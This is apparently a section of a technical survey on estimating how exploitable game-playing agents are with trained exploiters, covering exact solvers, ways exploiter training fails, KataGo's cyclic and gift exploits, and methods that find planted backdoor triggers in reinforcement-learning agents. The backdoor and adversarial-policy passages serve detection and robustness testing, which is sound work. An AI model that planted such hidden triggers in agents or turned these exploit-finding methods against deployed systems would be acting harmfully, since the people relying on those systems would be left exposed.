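The calibration does not support Naboulsi's inference that the trained agents' exploitability is below about 0.04. That threshold comes from the one-signal game, and it rose to 0.10 with three signals. If it kept rising by 0.03 per signal, it would reach 0.25 with eight, though there is no particular reason to expect a linear rise.

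The estimates stop being accurate below the threshold, but an exploiter can still detect weaknesses somewhat below it. With three signals, the estimate for a victim with an exploitability of 0.05 was 0.028, clearly above zero. An estimate of 0.000 in that game would therefore suggest an exploitability below 0.05, at least for victims of the same kind, but there is no such evidence for eight signals.

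Naboulsi acknowledges that the eight-signal result is an extrapolation, and offers as further evidence that the "resolution floor" in a smaller auction did not rise between one and four signals. But this floor is the standard error of the exploiter's measured winnings. It depends on how much the payoffs vary and how many games the exploiter plays, so it can stay flat even as the exploiter misses more of the available exploitability.

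Naboulsi also doubled the exploiter's training and enlarged its network, but the estimates for the two simple bidders did not change. This suggests that the exploiter had already found the strongest response it could learn against them. The trained agents' remaining errors may be harder to find.

The estimate of 0.071 is better evidence, because it shows that the exploiter can detect at least one fairly subtle weakness in the large game. The second bidder in the table ignores the *winner's curse*, which is that a bidder tends to win when its signals were too optimistic and so should bid below its estimate. The trained agents seem to have largely avoided this mistake. Naboulsi replaces negative results with zero, so the estimates of 0.000 omit some information. A clearly negative result would have shown that the exploiter did worse than a copy of the victim.

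The question could probably be settled without extrapolation. The eight-signal game is too large to search history by history, but a best response does not require that. Once the company's value $w$ is fixed, the two bidders' signals are independent. The exploiter therefore needs to know only how often the victim makes each bid $b'$ at each value:

$$q(b' \mid w) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid w)\,\pi(b' \mid s').$$

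Here $s'$ is a combination of eight signals and $\pi$ is the victim's strategy. When the exploiter sees its own signals $s$, its best bid is the $b$ that maximizes

$$\sum_w \Pr(w \mid s) \sum_{b'} q(b' \mid w)\,u(w,b,b'),$$

where $u(w,b,b')$ is its payoff. There are $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, signal combinations. Building the table $q$ takes one query to the victim's network for each, and finding all the best bids takes roughly 360 million multiplications per seat. An ordinary computer can do this. Naboulsi uses the same structure elsewhere in the paper to solve smaller auctions exactly.

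### Exact solvers for larger games

Until recently, most exact tests used very small games. Rudolph and colleagues made exact tests possible in larger games with their solvers for the last five games in the table. In the "phantom" and "dark" games, players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

| Game | Information states | Game states |
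|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 936 | 9,457 |
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | 24,576 | 294,883 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 5.99 million | 19.93 billion |
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 6.07 million | 19.12 billion |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.73 million | 235.93 million |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.31 million | 27.12 billion |
| 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.33 million | 29.31 billion |

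The best-response routine in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and algorithms, ran out of memory on all five, even with 256 gigabytes. The new solvers store one number for each sequence of a player's own observations and actions, which takes about a thousandth of the space needed for the whole game tree, and calculate payoffs as needed.

The larger games also test whether an agent can generalize. Rudolph and colleagues point out that in a game like Leduc poker, an agent sees the same few information states repeatedly and has to learn precise probabilities for them, while in a large game it mostly faces situations it has never seen. They make this argument about agents that learn to play well, but it applies equally to exploiters. An exploiter that trains on a million hands of Leduc poker can learn almost every decision by repetition, which is impossible in a game with 27 million information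 states.

So far, researchers have used the solvers mainly to measure how exploitable victims are, not to test exploiters. Rudolph and colleagues used learned estimates in two of the games, but only to check their version of the training method MMD against earlier work. They got about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex, close to the earlier 0.15 and 0.20. Two learned estimates can agree and both be too low, and the paper does not compare its estimates with exact values for the same agents.

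Existing agents could provide a proper calibration of exploiters. Rudolph and colleagues trained agents with seven methods in more than 7,000 runs and computed their exact exploitability. Training exploiters against a sample of these agents would show how much exploitability the exploiters miss when the victim's errors come from real training rather than added randomness.

*NashPG* could use the same approach. It gives exact exploitability for four games, including two of the five above, and trains PPO exploiters in three larger games. It argues that the exploiters' results are informative because they rank the training methods in broadly the same order as head-to-head matches do. Running the same exploiters in the four smaller games would be a more direct check, because head-to-head matches can also miss a strong player's weaknesses.

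The five games are still tiny compared with Go or no-limit hold'em, and computing exploitability exactly in larger games is difficult. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, describes 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex as the largest version of that game it could evaluate exactly with the available compute. Exploitability can be computed exactly in limit hold'em, which is far larger, but the method depends on the structure of poker.

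### Weaknesses in rare positions

The choice of victims, as well as game size, makes these calibrations hard to extrapolate. Most of the victims make mistakes in almost every position, whereas a strong trained agent may make them only in rare positions. In the auction, a victim that bids at random 5 percent of the time makes a random bid in about one game in twenty, however the exploiter plays, so the exploiter soon has thousands of examples to learn from.

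In a game where each player has ten legal moves per turn and perfect play leads to a draw, two victims can both have an exploitability of 1 but differ greatly in how hard they are to exploit. One always resigns, so any exploiter wins every game against it. The other plays perfectly unless the exploiter opens with a particular sequence of six moves, and then it resigns. An exploiter that tries moves at random will find that sequence about once in a million games, with no sign before the sixth move that it is getting closer. An exploiter's accuracy of 100 percent against the first victim therefore doesn't indicate how accurate it will be against the second.

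The auction cannot contain a weakness of this kind, because each bidder makes only one decision. The CFR+ victims are better for testing this, since their games have several moves and their errors vary from state to state. But after ten iterations they are still far from strong play.

ISMCTS-BR's result against Slumbot is one sign that accuracy against weak victims does not carry over to strong ones. These calibrations also do not test weaknesses like KataGo's cyclic one, because the exploiter may need more than a hundred moves to set up the capture.

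### Planted weaknesses

Researchers can test whether an exploiter finds rare weaknesses by planting one in an otherwise capable agent. *BACKDOORL* (2021), a security paper, describes how an attacker could train such an agent, which plays normally until its opponent makes certain trigger moves and then quickly loses. The agent learns by imitating two kinds of recorded games. In one, an expert plays an ordinary opponent. In the other, an agent trained to fail plays an opponent that makes the trigger moves.

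In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a trained opponent could find such triggers. For each type of simulated robot and each game, they prepared 50 agents with different random triggers and 50 clean agents. They froze each agent and trained a PPO opponent that received more reward when the agent did worse. The opponent acted for the first 10 steps (40 in the game with four-legged robots), then stood still for about 50 steps to see whether the agent collapsed.

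After 2,000 rounds of training, at least 37 percent of runs against humanoid agents and at least 12 percent of runs against four-legged agents had found a working trigger, compared with none of the runs against clean agents. Each run used a different random seed for the environment, and Guo and colleagues counted an agent as compromised if any run succeeded. In a separate test, one seed was enough to identify about 80 percent of the compromised agents in three of the games, and three seeds were enough for all of them.

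These figures are hard to reconcile. If each run finds the trigger 12 percent of the time, three independent runs will find it only about 32 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes about 24 runs. The lower rates may come from variants in which the triggered agent stands still or moves at random instead of failing quickly, since Guo and colleagues found those variants harder to detect. One failed run is weak evidence that an agent has no planted weakness.

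The test was also easier than a search for an unknown flaw. Guo and colleagues chose the number of steps partly by studying other agents with triggers, so they knew roughly what kind of weakness to look for. The planted weaknesses were sometimes broader than intended. In humanoid sumo, almost any unusual movement could make the compromised agents fall, and even an untrained opponent could trigger some of them. In several games, though, the triggers the opponents found looked much like the planted ones.

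*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the trained opponent with a tree search over sequences of moves. The search sometimes tries a random move and otherwise tries moves similar to the best one so far. It scores each move by the worst outcome for the victim found after it, rather than the average, because one working trigger is enough. The search found triggers in more than 99 percent of the humanoid tests. In simulated wireless networks with well-hidden triggers, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points over earlier methods, so those methods must have found fewer than 39 percent.

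Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can still miss rare triggers, and they suggest repeating it with several seeds. The search concentrates on moves that have already made the victim do worse. This helps when part of a trigger does some damage, but not when the victim plays normally until the trigger is complete. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) studies triggers that would make an even harder test. They are combinations of conditions that look normal for the environment but almost never occur together.

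None of these experiments compares the exploiter with an exact best response. They measure how often a search finds a planted weakness, not what share of the victim's exploitability it finds. The solvers of Rudolph and colleagues would allow both measurements in one experiment:

1. Start from a near-equilibrium strategy. In Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, Rudolph and colleagues computed one with an exploitability of about 0.0004.
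2. Choose an information state that the victim reaches only after an unusual series of moves by its opponent, and make the victim play badly there.
3. Compute the exact exploitability of the altered victim.
4. Train several exploiters, using the same method and budget as in the large game of interest.
5. Repeat with many positions, from common to very rare, and record how often the exploiters find the flaw and how much they win.

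Exact exploitability depends on how often a best response can reach the flawed position, but the flaw is harder to find if an exploiter rarely reaches that position while learning. Varying these two frequencies separately would show how rare a weakness can be before a given exploiter starts to miss it.

The test would be more relevant to programs like KataGo if the victims used search. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports the exact exploitability of tree-search agents in three small games with hidden information. In Leduc poker, one agent's exploitability rose from 0.91 to 1.21 when it began to infer the opponent's hidden card from their actions, because a worst-case opponent can act deceptively. This flaw is more natural than a planted trigger, and its effect is known exactly.

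Even these tests would not show whether an exploiter can find a trap that takes a hundred moves to set, because a game on a nine-cell board lasts only a few moves per player.

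## How exploiter training fails and makes an agent look stronger than it is

An exploiter that hasn't learned a best response wins less than a best response would, which makes the victim look stronger than it is. The table lists six ways this happens, and several can occur in the same training run.

| Failure | Typical sign | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| No learning signal | The exploiter loses every game and never improves | Start with weaker versions of the victim, or reward partial progress |
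| Very rare exploit | Results level off near zero | Save and replay unexpected wins, and look for signs of partial progress |
| Local optimum | Different seeds level off at different values | Use more seeds and more exploration |
| Wrong model of the victim | The search predicts more wins than the exploiter gets | Simulate more of the victim's real search |
| Too few actions, too small a network or too little memory | Results jump when researchers relax a limit | Relax one limit at a time |
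| Too little training or poor settings | Results are still rising at the end, or change with the settings | Train longer, and tune against a victim with a known weakness |

### No learning signal

An exploiter learns by comparing good results with bad ones, so it learns nothing if it loses every game. If each loss scores −1, the exploiter's value estimate settles at −1, and the advantage of every action is $-1 - (-1) = 0$. PPO multiplies each action's probability ratio by its advantage, so no change of strategy looks better than any other. Tree search has the same problem because, when the value head predicts a loss everywhere, the search spreads its visits according to the policy head, and training on those visits reinforces the probabilities the policy head already has.

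In the 2020 version of their paper on ISMCTS-BR, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues reported that their exploiter beat a chess agent trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. The agent's policy network was weak without search, so it probably still made plenty of exploitable mistakes. Timbers and colleagues attributed the exploiter's failure to a lack of signal. Someone who saw only the results could have concluded that the extra training had made the agent robust.

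A curriculum of weaker victims is the standard remedy, and it later helped the same method in Go. Another is to reward progress during the game, but this can teach the wrong behavior. An exploiter that earns a bonus for every hit may prolong a fight that it could win at once. One type of bonus avoids the problem. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score for how promising a position looks to the exploiter, with $\Phi = 0$ at the end of the game. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the bonus

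$$F(s,s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a full game these bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting position. This total is the same for every strategy, so the bonuses don't change the best response, but they give the exploiter feedback after each move.

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the language model GPT-4o designs the exploiter's reward. It writes candidate reward functions from a description of the task, a list of the task's variables and the results of earlier training, then picks the most effective candidate to guide the next round. Its reward for humanoid sumo combines frequent small rewards, occasional rewards for gaining an advantage over the opponent, and a bonus at the end. Exploiters trained this way succeeded more often than those with fixed rewards in three simulated-robot tasks and three driving tasks. But searching for a reward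 takes many training runs, so a fair comparison would give the fixed rewards the same total training budget.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a reward that arrives only on the last step, and only if the victim has failed its task. It trains a second model on these outcomes to estimate the reward at earlier steps. This spreads the existing signal over more steps, but if the victim never fails during training, every outcome is zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

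### Exploits too rare to find by chance

Consider a game that ends in a draw with perfect play, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. The victim plays perfectly in both seats unless its opponent's first ten moves follow one particular sequence, after which it resigns. The opponent has five choices for each move, so there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ possible sequences. An exploiter that plays a million random games finds the right one with probability

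$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{9{,}765{,}625}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.10.$$

The other 90 percent of the time, the exploiter never sees the victim resign. The best it can learn is to draw, so researchers report an estimate of 0 for a victim whose exploitability is 1, the maximum.

Finding the sequence once may not be enough either. With the usual clipping, PPO's objective gives no benefit for making an action more than about 20 percent more likely in one update. If all ten moves become 20 percent more likely, the whole sequence becomes about six times more likely, but the exploiter will still play it only once in 1.6 million games. Researchers should therefore save every unexpected win and replay its moves, which will win every time against a deterministic victim.

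Training can also make an exploit harder to find as the exploiter takes fewer random actions. The DQN exploiters in *Beyond Reasoning* gradually lowered their rate of random actions to 10 percent. With five choices, an exploiter at that rate picks any particular move it does not currently prefer 2 percent of the time. That is enough to discover an exploit that takes one or two such moves, but ten in a row would occur about once in $10^{17}$ games.

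An *exploration bonus* rewards the exploiter for trying new things. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) tests four. One rewards visiting all states evenly. Another rewards moving away from regions the exploiter has already explored, and an exploiter trained with it learned to block its victim in a natural way.

These bonuses help most when an exploiter keeps repeating the same few lines of play, and much less with the ten-move sequence. In a million games, even an explorer that never repeated a sequence would try only 10.2 percent of the possible sequences, while random play would have a 9.7 percent chance of success.

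The same paper warns that an exploration bonus can distract the exploiter late in training. Suppose one strategy wins 0.6 per game and earns a bonus of 0.1, while another wins 0.3 and earns a bonus of 0.5. If winnings and bonus have equal weight, training favors the second strategy, by 0.8 to 0.7. If the bonus has a tenth of that weight, training favors the first, by 0.61 to 0.35. Researchers can therefore reduce the weight as training continues, and should leave the bonus out of the reported winnings.

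In the ten-move example, a sign of partial progress would help the exploiter most. If it could tell after each move whether it was still on the right track, it would need about five tries per move, or roughly 50 in total. The victim's moves don't show this, but its internal computation might. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), exploiters could observe the victim's *latent state*, the values inside its neural network as it plays. They found weaknesses faster and more effectively than exploiters that saw only the game.

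But access to the latent state can invalidate the lower bound. In Go, both players see the same board, so the exploiter could in principle calculate these values from the victim's network. In poker, the values depend on the victim's cards, so an exploiter that reads them is in effect looking at the victim's hand. It is safer to use the extra information only in the value estimate during training, and to have the exploiter choose its actions from what a player would know. Holeček and Lisý similarly train their own game-playing agents using a value estimate based on both players' information and a strategy based on only one player's. The same arrangement would work for an exploiter and make its final strategy legal.

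### Local optima

An exploiter can also get stuck on a strategy that works fairly well, when every small change makes its results worse. Suppose its usual play wins 55 percent of games. A different opening wins 90 percent with the right follow-up and 40 percent without it. If the exploiter chooses the follow-up with probability $q$, the new opening wins

$$0.4 + 0.5q$$

of its games, which is better than 55 percent only if $q$ is above 0.3. An untrained exploiter might choose the follow-up 10 percent of the time. The opening then wins only 45 percent, so the exploiter learns to avoid it and gets fewer chances to practice the follow-up.

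Whether the exploiter escapes depends on whether it learns the follow-up before it learns to avoid the new opening. Chance strongly affects this, so a good first remedy is to train with several seeds and keep the best result. Researchers can also force the exploiter to use the new opening for part of its training, then drop the requirement once it has learned how to continue.

A rule that makes the exploiter wait can work for the same reason. The local best response for poker bets greedily, and it wins more against a player that always calls when it has to wait for later rounds to bet. Lisý and Bowling found that waiting raised its winnings from 39.1 to 80.7 big blinds per hand against a player that chooses legal actions at random. The local best response could have waited without the rule, so it needed no new action. However, a poorly chosen rule can make the exploiter worse.

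An exploiter stuck in a local optimum makes its victim look stronger than it is only when a more profitable exploit exists. For example, getting stuck on the pass exploit barely affected the bound for KataGo without search.

### A wrong model of the victim

A search-based exploiter with a good network can still choose bad moves if its search predicts the victim's replies wrongly. Suppose a trap wins if the victim makes a mistake and loses otherwise, while a quiet move leads to a draw. If the victim makes the mistake with probability $e$, the trap is worth $2e - 1$ and the quiet move is worth 0. If the search estimates $e$ as 0.7, it values the trap at 0.4, so the exploiter plays it. If the real probability is 0.1, the trap loses 0.8 per game on average.

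The opposite error hides a weakness completely. If the model of the victim always finds the right reply to a trap but the real victim often does not, the search rejects the trap, and the exploiter never learns that it works.

Small errors also accumulate over a long plan. A model that predicts each reply correctly 95 percent of the time gets 20 replies in a row right only about 36 percent of the time, and a trap like the cyclic exploit takes many more than 20 replies to set up.

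The pass exploiter modeled KataGo with eight visits poorly because it simulated only KataGo's policy head, not its search. The same exploiter won far more games once it simulated the search.

Researchers can detect this failure by comparing the exploiter's predictions with real games. They can record how often the victim plays the predicted reply, particularly just before the exploiter loses its advantage. They can also compare the predicted win rate with the actual one. If the predicted rate is 80 percent and the actual rate is 20 percent, the exploiter's model of the victim is probably wrong, although the error could also be in its value head. Fully simulating the victim often takes too much compute for training, but it may be feasible in a few hundred test games.

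### Restrictions on actions, network and memory

Researchers often limit an exploiter's actions to make learning easier, but the exploiter then cannot find exploits that need the excluded actions. Lisý and Bowling tested this with three simple poker players that ignore their cards. The table gives the local best response's winnings in big blinds per hand.

| Actions open to the exploiter | Rounds in which it uses them | Always calls | Calls or raises equally often | Random legal action |
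|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 0 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all in | All four | 34.0 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all in | Last two | 49.0 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

A player that always calls loses about 50 big blinds per hand to a best response, yet it looks unexploitable against an exploiter that can never bet. Going all in is especially useful against the random player because it leaves only two legal replies, fold and call, so the player folds half its hands, including many that would have won. The table also shows that waiting until the last two rounds more than doubles the exploiter's winnings from the random player when the exploiter can bet, but nearly eliminates them when it can only fold or call.

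The effect is just as large for more complex victims. Timbers and colleagues cite a case where changing only the available bet sizes moved the local best response's result against one fixed strategy from −867 to 46 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The first result gives no useful bound, while the second shows that the strategy is exploitable.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* traces many of these weaknesses to *translation*, in which a poker program that has planned for only a few bet sizes treats any other bet as one of those sizes. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the program treats a bet of 150 as a bet of 100. A hand that wins 35 percent of the time should call a bet of 100, because calling earns $0.35 \times 200 - 0.65 \times 100 = 5$ chips on average. Calling a bet of 150 with the same hand earns $0.35 \times 250 - 0.65 \times 150 = -10$. An exploiter limited to the program's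 own bet sizes can't bet 150, so it never triggers this mistake.

Lisý and Bowling attribute considerably more of the programs' exploitability to the way the programs group different hands and play them alike than to weaknesses that depend on unusual bets. An exploiter can take advantage of this grouping with ordinary bets.

Limited memory can hide a weakness in the same way. Suppose a victim plays repeated rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random in each odd-numbered round and repeating that move in the next round. An exploiter that remembers the victim's last move and tracks the round number can win every even-numbered round, for an average of 0.5 per round. An exploiter without memory can't distinguish the victim from a random player, so it earns nothing on average. A network too small to tell important positions apart causes a similar loss.

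Removing every limit on the exploiter's actions at once can create a new problem, because more actions make good sequences harder to find. Three decisions with four actions each give 64 possible sequences, while folding, calling and 56 bet sizes give 195,112. Training often works better with a small set of actions first and more added later. Researchers can compare the exploiter's results before and after each change, and a clear rise shows that the earlier limit mattered.

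An exploiter that copies the victim's design can easily miss whatever the victim's own training missed. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) studies simulated electricity markets in which trained agents submit bids. To test whether one agent could do better, it freezes the others and retrains that agent with the same learning algorithm and the same representation of bids as before. The paper treats a sufficiently small estimated gain as a sign that the agents are near an equilibrium, but the gain could also be small because both rounds of training missed the same profitable kind of bid. A large gain would be reliable evidence that the agents are not near an equilibrium. A small gain would be more informative if a second exploiter, with a different algorithm and a different representation of bids, also found only a small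 gain.

### Too little training, or the wrong settings

Progress toward an exploit can be slow and then sudden. If the cyclic exploiter's training had stopped after 220 million steps, it would have won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Dividing a training budget among many short runs reduces the risk of relying on an unlucky seed but increases the risk of stopping too early. If an exploit takes three million steps to learn, ten runs of one million steps will all miss it, and their close agreement will make the low estimate of exploitability look reliable. A reasonable compromise is to start with several short runs and continue the most promising ones for much longer.

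Training settings affect which exploits the learner favors. Many methods *discount* later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for every move that passes. A certain win after 200 moves is then worth only $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, while a line of play that earns an average of 0.2 after ten moves is worth 0.18, so training favors the weaker exploit. The real game has no discount, so a setting that works well in short games can make the exploiter miss a better exploit that takes many moves.

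Learning methods also differ in how much tuning they need. Holeček and Lisý chose not to train their game-playing agents with *REINFORCE*, a simple method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow them, because its results depended too much on its settings. Exploiters trained with such a method are also too sensitive to settings. Researchers can tune them against victims with known weaknesses, then keep the settings fixed for the victims they want to compare. If they tune further against one victim, they need to do the same amount of tuning against the others.

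### Checking a run that found little

A learning curve is most useful when it is still rising, because more training will then probably raise the bound. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the exploiter may have reached a best response, be stuck, or have no learning signal. In the ten-move example, the curve is flat at zero until the exploiter finds the sequence.

Doubling the budget has a similar limitation. If the extra training raises the winnings, the first budget was too small, but unchanged winnings don't show that it was large enough. In the ten-move example, after a million random games without success, another million have only a 10 percent chance of finding the sequence, so the most likely outcome is two estimates of 0, both wrong by the maximum amount.

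Testing the exploiter on a victim known to be weak can reveal broken code or unsuitable settings. The exploiters trained against Solly passed this check on its earliest version, so their lower winnings against later versions did not come from a basic fault in the method. But the chess exploiter would also have passed, because it beat the agent with 50,000 training steps, and it still failed against the one with 100,000.

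Training exploiters against a series of saved versions of the victim is more useful than training against a single weak version. If an exploiter's winnings drop sharply from one version to the next, a likely explanation is that it lost its training signal. Researchers can save more versions in between to make the steps smaller. They can also take the exploiter that beat the earlier version and continue training it against the later one. In small games, they can compare the results with exact best responses.

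### Agreement among different learners

Another check is to train exploiters with different methods and see whether they get similar rewards. *Mean-Field Diffuser*, from May 2026, does this in three games with up to 10,000 agents. It freezes all agents but one and trains three exploiters to replace the remaining agent. The first uses REINFORCE and the second uses PPO. The third learns to estimate the future rewards of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate at each step.

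Each exploiter trained on 50,000 simulated games. Their results leveled off within 200 rounds of training, changing by less than 1 percent over the last 50. PPO and the greedy method each reached at least 97 percent of REINFORCE's value in two of the games and at least 94 percent in the third. A figure caption in the paper calls the highest of the three results a "tight" lower bound, meaning close to the true value.

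The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the paper doesn't specify whether the percentages compare the exploiters' total rewards or their gains over the original agent, and exploitability depends on the gains. Suppose the original agent earns 100 and an exploiter trained with REINFORCE earns 102. A second exploiter with 97 percent of that total would earn about 99, so the two exploiters' totals would agree closely even though only the first had improved on the original agent.

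The exploiters could also easily get similar total rewards in these games. In the Ising game, each agent chooses once between two actions and earns more by matching its neighbors, so most learners should find the best action. In Gaussian Squeeze, all agents share one reward, and one agent among thousands can barely change it, so three exploiters would get similar totals even if none of them had learned much.

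Battle, the third game, is a better test because two teams fight for up to 1,000 steps. But the greedy method improves one action at a time and relies on its existing estimate of what happens afterward. If it earns almost as much reward as the other two methods, there may be little to gain from longer plans, or the other two may also have failed to find longer plans that do better.

Different learners can produce the same wrong estimate because they miss the same exploits. REINFORCE and PPO explore mainly by sampling from their current strategies, so both rarely try long sequences of unlikely actions. In the ten-move example, if three independent learners each play a million random games, there is a 74 percent chance that all three miss the exploit and give an estimate of 0. Using three different algorithms does not change this figure if all three explore at random.

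Disagreement between exploiters is more informative than agreement, because if one reliably wins more than another from the same victim, the second has certainly fallen short of a best response. For example, a hand-tuned search won more from Slumbot than the trained exploiter ISMCTS-BR did, revealing a shortfall that ISMCTS-BR's own results could not have shown.

Agreement between exploiters is stronger evidence when their methods are likely to make different mistakes. These methods might include a tree search, a model-free learner and a search with hand-written rules. People can also serve as exploiters, as they did for the Street Fighter agents that Ding describes. They can form a plan after watching a few games and test it, without first finding it by chance.

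## One exploiter or many: finding distinct weaknesses

To measure how much a victim can lose, researchers need only the exploiter that wins the most, so training more exploiters helps only by giving them more chances to find a stronger one. Developers who want a list of weaknesses to repair also need the exploits that win less, because these still work after the largest weakness is fixed.

### How one exploit hides another

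Suppose a victim is vulnerable only to two traps, A and B. The table shows what an opponent earns per game with each strategy, before and after a repair.

| Opponent's strategy | Original victim | After repairing A | After repairing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap A | 0.80 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Trap B | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Copy of the victim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploitability | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Repairing trap A alone lowers exploitability only to 0.50. A developer who knew only about A might expect it to fall close to zero. Repairing B alone does not change exploitability, even though it is half of the work of repairing both traps.

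If trap A wins 80% of games against an agent and trap B wins 50%, an exploiter rewarded only for winning will settle on A. Playing B in one game out of ten would lower its average win rate from 0.80 to 0.77, so training removes B. The exploiter will keep using both traps only if it cannot use the same one every time. If A works only for Black and B only for White, the best response uses both, and exploitability is 0.65, the average of the two win rates.

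In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found a similar narrowing outside games. An attacker rewarded only for successful attacks on a language model succeeded more often as training went on, but its attacks became less varied.

### Different seeds

The simplest way to look for distinct weaknesses is to repeat the training with new random seeds. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues tried this in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) on the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Their exploiter controlled one attacking player, using some of the actions available on a human player's controller. Twenty runs took between 16 and 152 minutes each. Nine ended with a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other 11 with a backhand shot from the right.

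A different method later found at least eight other weaknesses in the goalkeeper. If a run has a 5 percent chance of ending in a particular exploit, 20 runs will all miss it 36 percent of the time. For a less profitable exploit, the chance may be close to zero, because a run that reaches it will usually continue to a more profitable one.

### Different starting checkpoints

An exploiter can also start from an earlier exploiter's network. Tseng and colleagues started most of their KataGo exploiters from the finished cyclic exploiter, and these learned new versions of the same exploit. To find a different exploit, they started from an earlier checkpoint of that exploiter, which had just learned to beat KataGo at one visit per move but had not yet discovered the cyclic exploit.

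The *gift exploit* came from training this early checkpoint against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had by then trained on cyclic positions for a year. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, which gives a lower bound of 0.82 on exploitability. Training the exploiter took 6 percent as much compute as training that network. The gift exploit works less well than the cyclic one when KataGo searches more.

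*Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) explains how the attack works. The exploiter sets up a position in which KataGo plays a stone that lets the exploiter capture two stones at once. KataGo then tries to capture one stone back, but that would recreate an earlier board position, which the *superko* rule forbids. This gives the exploiter time to rescue a group of its stones that had looked dead. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. Giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

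The same early checkpoint led back to a cyclic exploit when the victim was the KataGo network that had been through nine rounds of attack and defense.

| Exploiter's starting point | Against the December 2023 network | Against the nine-round network |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, before the cyclic exploit | Gift exploit, 91% at 512 visits | Cyclic exploit, 81% at 512 visits |
| Later checkpoint, already using the cyclic exploit | Cyclic exploit, 65% at 4,096 visits | Cyclic exploit, 91% at 512 visits |

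Each entry comes from a single training run, and the runs used different curricula, so the table only suggests that the starting point matters. The new cyclic exploit still resembled the early checkpoint's original play. The exploit gets KataGo to build a large ring containing *bamboo joints*, which are two pairs of stones separated by a gap. An opponent normally cannot cut such a joint. The exploiter threatens to cut one, and KataGo's defense fills the ring's last empty point. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of many loose stones. With 4,096 visits it usually does, and the exploiter wins only 4 percent of games.

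An exploiter that began as a copy of its victim, the original KataGo network, made no progress against it in 50 million training steps.

### Rewards for exploration

Zheng and colleagues tested four exploration bonuses in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*. Let $d(s)$ be the share of its time that play spends in state $s$. The *state-coverage* bonus, for visiting all states evenly, is the entropy

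$$-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s).$$

The *policy-coverage* bonus encourages the exploiter to leave explored regions by applying the same formula to visits by all its versions so far. The *risk* bonus rewards drawing the victim toward a chosen state, such as the victim's starting state. The *divergence* bonus rewards the exploiter for acting differently from a second network that imitates the exploiter's past versions.

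The policy-coverage bonus raised the exploiter's win rate from 60 to 84 percent in You Shall Not Pass and from 47 to 57 percent in Kick and Defend. The bonus can count new states of the exploiter's body, the victim's, or both. In You Shall Not Pass, counting only the exploiter's states brought the win rate back down to 60 percent. New poses apparently helped the exploiter only when they also put the victim in new situations.

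Different victims were vulnerable to different bonuses. In another set of tests, the attacker slightly altered the sensor readings of simulated walking robots. The table shows the average reward of two robots trained with the same defense, so a lower number means a more damaging attack.

| Attack | Four-legged robot | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,359 | 3,842 |
| No bonus | 3,125 | 3,508 |
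| State coverage | 3,228 | 3,144 |
| Policy coverage | 3,156 | 2,868 |
| Risk | 2,611 | 3,620 |
| Divergence | 3,125 | 3,469 |

The risk bonus produced the strongest attack on the four-legged robot and the weakest on the two-legged one. Testing the two-legged robot with that bonus alone would have shown a 6 percent drop in reward, while the policy-coverage bonus caused a 25 percent drop. Zheng and colleagues recommend trying policy coverage first and then each of the other bonuses separately, because combined bonuses can work against each other.

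These bonuses are mainly a way to find a larger loss, and several runs can still finish with the same exploit.

### No reward for repeating an exploit

To get a list of exploits, Fuchs and colleagues changed the reward after each run. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an exploiter until it scores on 90 percent of its attempts or stops improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record its most common type of shot and the average position it shoots from.
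3. Train a new exploiter that gets no reward for a goal if an earlier exploiter used the same type of shot from within 2 meters.
4. Add the new exploiter's shot to the record and return to step 3.

Ten rounds took 14 hours and produced ten scoring patterns, including both patterns from the 20 ordinary runs. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the patterns matched exploits that human testers had found in hours of play. All ten exploiters beat the same goalkeeper. Patching the goalkeeper after each discovery would also have forced the exploiters to find new patterns, but each one would then have faced a different goalkeeper.

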